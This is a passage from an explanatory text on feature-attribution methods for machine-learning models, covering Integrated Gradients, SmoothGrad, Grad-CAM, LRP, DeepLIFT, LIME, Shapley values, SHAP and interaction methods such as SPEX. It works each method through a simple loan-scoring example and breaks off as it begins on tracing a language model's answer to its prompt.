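Each point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has the form (α, α), and its weighted sum is 3α, which reaches the cap at α = 1/3. The gradient is (1, 2) for the first third of the line and (0, 0) for the rest, so the average gradients are 1/3 and 2/3. Both features change by 1, so the scores are 1/3 for income and 2/3 for the repayment record.

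From (0.5, 0), the weighted sum starts at 0.5 and grows by 2.5α, so it reaches the cap at α = 0.2. Income moves by only 0.5 and gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The repayment record moves by 1 and gets 1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

Both pairs add up to the difference in loan score, 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. To see why completeness always holds, write g(α) for the model's output at the point α. As α grows, every feature moves at once, and by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

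g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

Each term of this sum is one feature's share of the change at that moment. Integrating a term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's score, and integrating the whole sum gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). In the loan model starting from (0, 0), the output rises at rate 3 (1 from income and 2 from the repayment record) until it reaches the cap. The argument requires the output to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point of the line.

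Some functions fail that last condition. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the example of max(x1, x2), the larger of two inputs, on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The inputs are equal everywhere on this line, so the function has no gradient at any point along it and integrated gradients is undefined.

### How many steps

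For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software computes the gradient at a number of points on the line and averages. Suppose we divide the line from (0, 0) into five equal steps and take the midpoint of each:

| α | Weighted sum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | (1, 2) |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | (1, 2) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | (0, 0) |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | (0, 0) |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | (0, 0) |

The average gradients are 2/5 and 4/5, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.8. They total 1.2, but the difference to be explained is 1, so five steps are too few. Twenty steps give 0.35 and 0.70, a total of 1.05, and fifty give 0.34 and 0.68, a total of 1.02.

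Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and suggest adding steps until the totals roughly agree. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step instead of the middle. With five steps, it would give 0.2 and 0.4, which are too low rather than too high. Agreement between the totals is good evidence that the result is accurate, but not proof, because errors in different features can cancel.

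The method also works on text. Language models first convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the method computes gradients with respect to those numbers. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. A common baseline is an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that classified questions by the type of answer they required, it credited sensible cues such as "how many", but also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the team to a flaw in the network's design.

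### The axioms, and what uniqueness requires

The 2017 paper defended the method by listing properties that any attribution should have, since its authors found no test that could separate a bad attribution from a badly behaved model:

- **Sensitivity(a):** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. (This is a different notion from sensitivity in the sense of small changes.)
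- **Sensitivity(b),** also called dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Symmetry preservation:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

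The plain gradient violates sensitivity(a). An applicant at (0, 1) differs from (0, 0) only in her repayment record and scores 1 instead of 0, but her gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients satisfies everything on the list, and methods that follow other routes from baseline to input satisfy everything except symmetry preservation. The choice of route can greatly change the attributions. In the loan model, raising income first takes the score from 0 to 1 before the repayment record changes, so income gets the full point. Raising the repayment record first gives it the full point instead.

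Sundararajan and colleagues cited a theorem from economics about sharing joint costs to argue that only such path methods satisfy the axioms other than symmetry. They argued that adding symmetry then leaves only the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn review counterexamples that later researchers found to both steps. The cost-sharing theorem applies to machine learning only with an extra assumption called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. Even with this assumption, the axioms also allow averages over many paths, such as Shapley values.

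Symmetry preservation does not constrain the scores of features whose values differ. A method could follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but raise income first when it starts from (0.5, 0). It would then give scores of 0.5 and 0 where Integrated Gradients gives 0.1 and 0.4, without violating the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule this out by also requiring that the scores stay the same when someone changes a feature's units or zero point. The method must then use a path of the same shape for every input and baseline, so if the path is straight in one case, it must be straight in all.

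They prove uniqueness from several sets of assumptions:

| Methods considered | Assumptions that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single path on which no feature turns back | Symmetry preservation; no dependence on units |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; non-decreasing positivity; no dependence on units; proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness; linearity; dummy; non-decreasing positivity; a feature with a larger gradient everywhere gets at least as large a score per unit moved |
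| Methods for smooth (analytic) functions | A fixed split for products of powers; scores that converge as polynomials approximate the function |

Proportionality requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. If the lender records repayment on a scale from 0 to 2, the loan score depends only on the sum of the two values, and the applicant who was at (1, 1) now has values of 1 and 2. The feature scores must then be in the ratio 1 to 2, and completeness makes them 1/3 and 2/3. Someone who thinks the two features deserve equal credit, because either alone would have been enough, rejects proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more natural for dividing profits among investors than for explaining models.

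The split for products is easier to accept. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2, with both features equal to 2 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the credit to x1, while Shapley values give half to each feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best. Their theorems show what a user commits to by choosing Integrated Gradients.

### Averaging over noise

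Saliency maps of photographs often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might matter to the network, or the gradient might vary so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them means little. They found support for the second explanation when they gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel varied widely.

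Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n noisy copies of the image, computes a saliency map M for each and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + random noise)

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps barely changed beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey explain that averaging the signed gradients estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but averaging their absolute values does not.

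SmoothGrad does not solve saturation. For the applicant at (1, 1), with noise of 0.2 on each feature, only about four in a million noisy copies fall below the cap, so her average gradient is still practically zero. Three-quarters of the copies would also have an income or repayment value above 1, which the lender never records. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range copies as themselves a source of noise, and reports them in almost every SmoothGrad map, in proportions as high as 12.6%.

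The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, meaning the highlights stayed on the object. This makes the maps easier to read, but if a network relied on the background, its map should highlight the background.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, scan an image for patterns and record the results in feature maps, grids that show where each pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer in three steps:

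1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in each feature map, and average it over the positions. This gives the map a single weight.
2. At each position, multiply each map's value by its weight and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with zero, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose one feature map has a weight of 0.5 and another a weight of −1. At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1. At a position where they are 4 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so Grad-CAM shows nothing there.

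According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), people usually choose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to best balance meaningful patterns with information about where they are. The result is a coarse, class-specific patch, so the patch for "dog" can differ from the patch for "cat" in the same photograph. The method does not satisfy completeness, and dropping the negative totals hides regions that counted against the class. Averaging the gradients over positions can also make the map misrepresent the prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason.

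### Passing relevance back layer by layer

Other methods change the rules of backpropagation. Guided backpropagation, for instance, discards negative values during the backward pass. Its maps are sharp, but they can miss features that lowered the output, and the method does badly in tests that randomise the network's weights.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output f(x) as a quantity of "relevance" to distribute. The relevance R_j of each unit j passes to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its weighted sum:

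R_i = Σ_j [x_i·w_ij / Σ_k x_k·w_kj] × R_j

Here w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except where constant terms absorb some of it. If the loan model is a single unit that adds 1 and 2 and then applies the cap, its relevance of 1 splits into 1/3 and 2/3.

The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a unit, the sum is 0.1, and the inputs receive 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Users often apply different rules to different layers. Sarpong and Commey report that this gives better results than any single rule but leaves more choices to justify.

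DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, instead divides the change in output between the baseline and the input among the input features. It runs the network on both and records how much every unit changed. For a unit that applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum, the Rescale rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its sum. This ratio, called a multiplier, replaces the gradient, and multipliers combine across layers by their own chain rule. In the loan model, starting from (0, 0), the sum rises by 3 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. Income contributed 1 to the sum and gets 1/3, and the repayment record contributed 2 and gets 2/3. Starting from (0.5, 0), the multiplier is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so income gets 0.1 and the repayment record gets 0.4.

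These are exactly the Integrated Gradients scores, without any steps along a line. The match is exact because the loan model applies one non-linear function to one weighted sum. In larger networks the methods can differ, and the scores from DeepLIFT and LRP can then depend on how someone wrote the function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always produce the same output. They use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

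- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for network A but 2 and −1 for network B, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule and the standard LRP rules as implementation-invariant, but this example shows otherwise. The loan model has the same problem under LRP. Written with a ReLU, it becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − 2·x2). The ReLU is zero for the applicant at (1, 1), so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to her features.

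The argument for DeepLIFT is stronger when an output depends on two features together. For the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule give all the credit to x1. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, and their RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately, gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the same function and called the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". But setting x2 to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so a score of zero from Integrated Gradients does not mean that removing the feature would leave the output unchanged.

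Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that had to detect whether two short patterns were both present in simulated DNA. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in one layer corrected this. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient × input, which suggests that saturation is not a problem in every network.

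### Cost, access and choice

| Method | Work for one explanation | Access needed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | One backward pass | Gradients at the input | No, except gradient × input in special cases such as a linear model with no constant |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20–300 passes | Gradients at the input | Yes, up to numerical error |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 passes | Gradients at the input | No |
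| Grad-CAM | One backward pass | A convolutional layer and its gradients | No |
| LRP | One modified backward pass | Every layer, with a rule for each type | The total is f(x), less what constants absorb |
| DeepLIFT | One run on the baseline and one modified backward pass | Every layer, with a rule for each type | Yes |

A customer who can only send inputs to a company's model and see the outputs cannot use any of these methods. They also do not suit decision trees, whose output jumps at certain input values and has a gradient of zero everywhere else.

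For someone with access to the model, the plain gradient is enough to measure sensitivity, and Integrated Gradients is a sensible default for measuring contributions. Integrated Gradients works with ordinary gradient software and does not depend on how the network is written, and users can detect a bad approximation by checking the total of its scores. DeepLIFT is worth the extra setup when there are millions of predictions to explain, or when the output is likely to depend on features in combination. Grad-CAM suits a user who wants to know roughly which part of a photograph supported a class and does not need the scores to add up. LRP also needs only one pass, but its users have to report which rule they applied in each layer, because another rule could have given different scores.

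## Computing influence by removing inputs

Ablation needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including decision trees and commercial chatbots. Ablation methods differ in which features they remove together and how they combine the results.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method ablates one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

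This takes one run for each feature, plus one for the original input. It works well for the second loan applicant, at (0.2, 0.1). With a baseline of (0, 0), her loan score drops from 0.4 to 0.2 if we remove either her income or her repayment record. Each feature gets 0.2, and the two add up to her score.

For the applicant at (1, 1), both scores are zero, because either feature alone is enough to reach the cap. When an output needs both features, leave-one-out gives too much credit instead of too little. For the model x1·x2 at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. A feature's contribution depends on which other features are present, but leave-one-out measures it only when all the others are.

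### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes features in many random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose features that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. Describe each altered input by a list z, with a 1 for every feature kept and a 0 for every feature ablated.
2. Draw a large number of these lists at random, and run the model on the input that each one describes.
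3. Give each altered input a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model, g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i·z_i, that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))². To keep the surrogate short, use a lasso to choose at most K features, then fit their coefficients by least squares.
5. Report the coefficients φ_i as the scores.

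Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure had not revealed that the classifier relied on such words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

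The loan model shows how much depends on the weighting. There are only four versions of the application at (1, 1). The loan score is 0 with both features ablated and 1 in the other three cases. Suppose LIME draws all four equally often, and that ablating one feature multiplies an input's weight by w. Ablating both doubles the squared distance, so it multiplies the weight by w². The least-squares coefficient is then w/(1 + w) for each feature:

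| Weight with one feature ablated | Weight with both ablated | Score for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

As w shrinks, the scores approach zero, as in leave-one-out, because the inputs with one feature missing count for far more than the input with both missing. Only the input with both missing shows that the features matter. The choice of σ therefore determines how much of the input may be removed at once, and no value is obviously right.

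The model runs only on the altered inputs that are sampled. A 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ versions with words removed, so a few thousand draws cover a tiny fraction of them, and a second run with different draws can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users of LIME should not overlook this source of uncertainty. Repeating the procedure a few times is an easy way to see how much the scores vary.

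Even with unlimited samples, a linear surrogate may fit badly. When the samples are weighted equally, the surrogate for the loan model has a constant of 0.25 and predicts a score of 1.25 for the intact application, although no score can exceed 1. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended measuring the fit on the sampled inputs and showing it to the user. They also pointed out that the chosen features cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", removing patches will not explain why, because every patch has the same tone.

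### The Shapley value

We can also start at the baseline and add features one at a time. The result then depends on the order. In the loan model, starting from (0, 0), whichever feature we add first gets the full point.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In the loan example, each feature gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If we start from (0.5, 0) instead, the score is already 0.5. Whichever feature comes first raises it to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 1/4.

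In general, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values. With d features, the score for feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is how much the output changes when i is added to S. With three features, i comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third. When it comes second, each of the other two features comes first equally often. Leave-one-out uses only the case where i comes last.

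Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a set of four axioms for every possible v. Completeness (which game theorists call efficiency), dummy and linearity are the same as for Integrated Gradients, with v in place of the model. The fourth axiom, symmetry, requires two features to get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. If an output is 1 when every member of some group of features is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives zero to the features outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally among the members. Any v is a weighted sum of such outputs, so linearity determines each feature's share of v. The loan model's output from (0, 0) is 1 if income is present, plus 1 if the repayment record is present, minus 1 if both are. Income therefore gets 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

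The theorem does not define "absent". A fixed baseline, a marginal average and a conditional average each define a different v, and therefore different Shapley values.

### Two complete methods that disagree

| Method | From (0, 0): income, repayment | From (0.5, 0): income, repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (uses no baseline) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
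| LIME, weight halved per ablation | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.1, 0.4 |

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, and both are exact here, but they give different attributions for the same applicant and baseline. From the baseline (0.5, 0), one method assigns equal credit to income and the repayment record, while the other assigns the repayment record four times as much credit as income.

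Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagree because they evaluate the model at different points. Shapley values use only the four inputs at which each feature has either its baseline or its actual value. With a baseline of (0, 0), the loan scores at these inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Swapping the two features leaves these scores unchanged, so the symmetry axiom requires equal credit. The repayment record counts twice as much as income, but this shows up only at intermediate points such as (0.2, 0.2), which Integrated Gradients passes through. If the lender made the repayment record count ten times as much as income, the Shapley values would still be 1/2 and 1/2, while Integrated Gradients would give 1/11 and 10/11.

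Sundararajan and Najmi describe a way to get from Shapley values to Integrated Gradients. They divide each feature's change from baseline to actual value into small steps, compute Shapley values with each step treated as a separate feature, and add up the values for each original feature. For the loan model with baseline (0, 0), the totals happen to be exactly 1/3 and 2/3 when each feature's change is cut in half, and 0.35 and 0.65 when it is cut into thirds. As the steps get smaller, the paths produced by random orderings stay closer to the straight line from baseline to input, and the totals converge to the Integrated Gradients scores.

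The choice between the two methods can also be stated as a choice between axioms. Both satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry, and neither depends on the units of measurement. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets these conditions and also satisfies proportionality. If proportionality is replaced with demand monotonicity, the only method is the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

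The Shapley value is the more natural choice for a feature that is either present or absent, such as a document in a chatbot's prompt, because the intermediate points mean little. Income does take intermediate values, so someone who wants the scores to reflect the model's weights has a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients. An applicant who rejects proportionality may still prefer the Shapley value's equal credit.

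### SHAP as a version of LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier uses of Shapley values all explain an output with the same kind of surrogate, a constant plus one number for each feature present. They set three requirements for these numbers. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model on the intact input. Missingness requires features that are missing from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its number must not fall. They concluded that only Shapley values meet all three requirements, and named their version SHAP.

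Sundararajan and Najmi found a mistake in this argument. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order also meets all three requirements. In the loan model, such a method could always add income first and give it the full point. Ruling this out requires the symmetry axiom, which Lundberg and Lee had called redundant. The conclusion holds once that axiom is included.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in two tasks, with 30 and 52 participants. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. These results are evidence that people find the Shapley division fair in small cases they fully understand, but not that it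 is faithful to a large model.

The most useful result in the paper may be the one about LIME's weights. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen theirs by judgement. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression returns exact Shapley values if it covers every altered input, puts no limit on the number of features and uses these weights, where |z| is the number of features kept:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [(d choose |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)]

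With four features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 1/4 to an input that keeps one or three of them and 1/8 to an input that keeps two. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are removed, but KernelSHAP's are as high for a nearly empty input as for a nearly full one. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full inputs, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at both. For the loan model with baseline (0, 0), this fixes φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 1. The model outputs 1 for the other two inputs, so the regression minimises (1 − φ_1)² + (1 − φ_2)², which gives φ_1 = φ_2 = 1/2.

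### The cost of exact scores

There are 2^d ways to keep or ablate d features, and the exact calculation uses all of them.

| Features | Runs for leave-one-out | Runs for exact Shapley values | Time for the exact values at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

These figures are for one baseline, and averaging over a hundred baselines multiplies them by a hundred. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

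Beyond that, users have to estimate the scores. One way is to average what each feature adds over randomly drawn orders. In the loan model, a single order gives scores of 1 and 0, and the average of a hundred orders is typically within about 0.05 of the true 1/2. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Each order takes about one run of the model per feature, which Sundararajan and colleagues considered a serious drawback for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels would need 10,000 runs for one order, far more than Integrated Gradients usually needs for a whole explanation. KernelSHAP instead fits its regression to a sample of altered inputs and estimates all the scores at once. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer runs than sampling orders to reach the same accuracy.

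The structure of some models makes the exact scores faster to compute. With marginal removal, the scores for a linear model follow directly from its weights and the average of each feature. For a model that outputs the largest of its d inputs, an algorithm that first sorts the inputs can compute the scores in on the order of d² steps.

TreeSHAP extends exact calculation to ensembles of decision trees, which are widely used on tabular data. An input's path to a leaf depends only on the features tested along the way, so the algorithm can go down each tree once, tracking how much each branch contributes for all sets of features at the same time. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that product is 80,000, however many columns the table has. One version of TreeSHAP averages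 over a reference dataset, and the other estimates conditional averages from the training examples that went down each branch. A report of TreeSHAP scores should state which version produced them.

Neural networks have no equally clean shortcut. Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's chain rule to combine Shapley values for small parts of a network, but the combined scores lose the guarantees of Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x1·x2·x3, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives the inputs scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, whose true Shapley values are 1/3 for each input.

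### What one score per feature hides

Three quite different models can give the applicant at (1, 1) the same Shapley values:

| Model | Output with income only | Output with repayment only | Output with both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| min(1, x1 + 2·x2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |

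In the first model each feature contributes separately, in the loan model either one is enough, and in the product both are needed. An applicant would want to know which case applies to her, because losing one feature would lower her score by half a point in the first, leave it unchanged in the second, and reduce it to zero in the third.

The last column tells them apart. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, say that features interact when no sum of functions, each leaving out one of them, can reproduce the model. For two features, this comes down to a comparison of four outputs:

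f(both) − f(income only) − f(repayment only) + f(neither)

For the loan model it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value means that the features' effects overlap, and a positive value means that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

With more than two features, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present, so interaction indices average it over sets of other features. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, scores single features and groups up to a chosen size, and the scores together satisfy completeness. For the loan applicant, with pairs as the largest group, it gives 1 to income, 1 to the repayment record and −1 to the pair, which fully describes how the model behaves on the four inputs.

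A positive interaction is easy to misread. Tsang and colleagues discuss a film review that contains "bad" and "awful". Each word alone lowers the output a lot, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive. A reader could take this to mean that the pair made the review sound better. They propose instead reporting a group's joint effect, which is the output with only that group present minus the output at the baseline. For the loan applicant's two features, this is +1. To find the groups, their method checks every pair for an interaction twice, once with the rest of the input intact and once with the rest at the baseline, and then merges interacting pairs that share a feature. This takes about 10,100 runs for a hundred features. Both checks can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are present and others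 are absent.

### Interactions among hundreds of inputs

Language models depend heavily on interactions between words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are both negative words, but together they express praise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) observes that methods that score words one at a time give both a positive score, and a reader cannot tell that the praise comes from the combination. Longer texts have too many combinations to check. A 100-word passage contains about 79 million groups of up to five words, and most interaction indices before *SPEX* were limited to around 20 features.

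SPEX avoids checking them one by one by assuming that only a few groups matter. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. If t1 is +1 when income is present and −1 when it is ablated, and t2 does the same for the repayment record, the loan model from (0, 0) is

0.75 + 0.25·t1 + 0.25·t2 − 0.25·t1·t2

This is a Fourier transform for functions of on-off inputs. The last coefficient is −1/4, a quarter of the interaction (−1). An input of hundreds of words has one coefficient for every possible group of words, but Kang and colleagues report that nearly all are close to zero and that the large ones mostly involve fewer than five features.

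SPEX finds the large coefficients by ablating features in patterns chosen so that each batch of runs adds many coefficients together into a few totals. Because large coefficients are rare, many of the totals contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the batch with certain features switched between kept and removed. Whether this flips the coefficient's sign depends on which features belong to its group, so the sequence of signs identifies the group. SPEX decodes the sequence with an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a phone recover a message from a noisy signal. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 takes about 1.5 times as many runs.

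To measure the benefit, Kang and colleagues ablated random sets of features and checked how well each surrogate predicted the output. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In the loan model, the best surrogate without an interaction term has an R² of 2/3, and adding the term raises it to 1. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score features individually. The largest model tested was a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

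The main obstacle is the number of runs, about 20,000 for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this by a factor of ten, using the fact that large interactions tend to build on smaller ones. When a group was important, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member were important too. Ensembles of decision trees are good at learning this pattern because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX therefore ablates random sets of words, trains such an ensemble to predict the language model's output, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full ensemble. A pair of words that matters only in combination would be harder to find this way, because neither word alone has an effect for the trees to detect first.

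Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso, the kind of sparse surrogate that ContextCite uses to trace chatbots' answers to their sources. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25% better, and its lead grew with the number of runs. They left out SHAP because its R² in the earlier SPEX experiments was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. This is a milder criticism of SHAP than it seems, because Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full input and the baseline, but their definition doesn't ensure that they predict the output well when half the words are missing.

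*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes interaction indices directly from the trees. The earlier method, ProxySPEX, reads Fourier coefficients off the trees, keeps enough of them to account for 95% of their total squared size, and converts them into whichever index the user wants. ProxySPEX comes close to ProxySHAP's values if it keeps nearly all the coefficients, but the conversion then becomes much slower.

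The results are still hard to read even when they can be computed faster. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that SPEX and ProxySPEX are more faithful than single-feature scores, but that researchers still find complex combinations of words and phrases difficult to interpret. It is also awkward to check these combinations against human judgement, because the people who annotated the texts marked the relevant words without indicating which ones worked together.

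## Tracing a language model's answer to parts of its prompt

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text it reads at the next step. Each token of the answer therefore depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The loan model returns a single number, so it is clear what to explain, but a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and the prompt may contain several documents and thousands of tokens.

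### Turning an answer into a number

Researchers usually keep the answer fixed and measure how its probability changes when they alter the prompt. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. If deleting one sentence from the prompt lowers the last probability to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, the answer's probability falls to 0.036, so the sentence made the answer ten times as likely. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with natural logarithms. In this example, the log-probability drops by 2.3.

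The same approach works for a single statement in the middle of an answer. We keep everything the model wrote before the statement and use only the probabilities of the statement's own tokens. Keeping the earlier text can hide the statement's dependence on the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", based on a prompt that mentions the year of birth. Deleting the year from the prompt makes the first sentence less likely, but it may have little effect on the second, because "1990" still appears earlier in the answer.

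### Causing a statement and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues (2023) distinguished contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support that statement.

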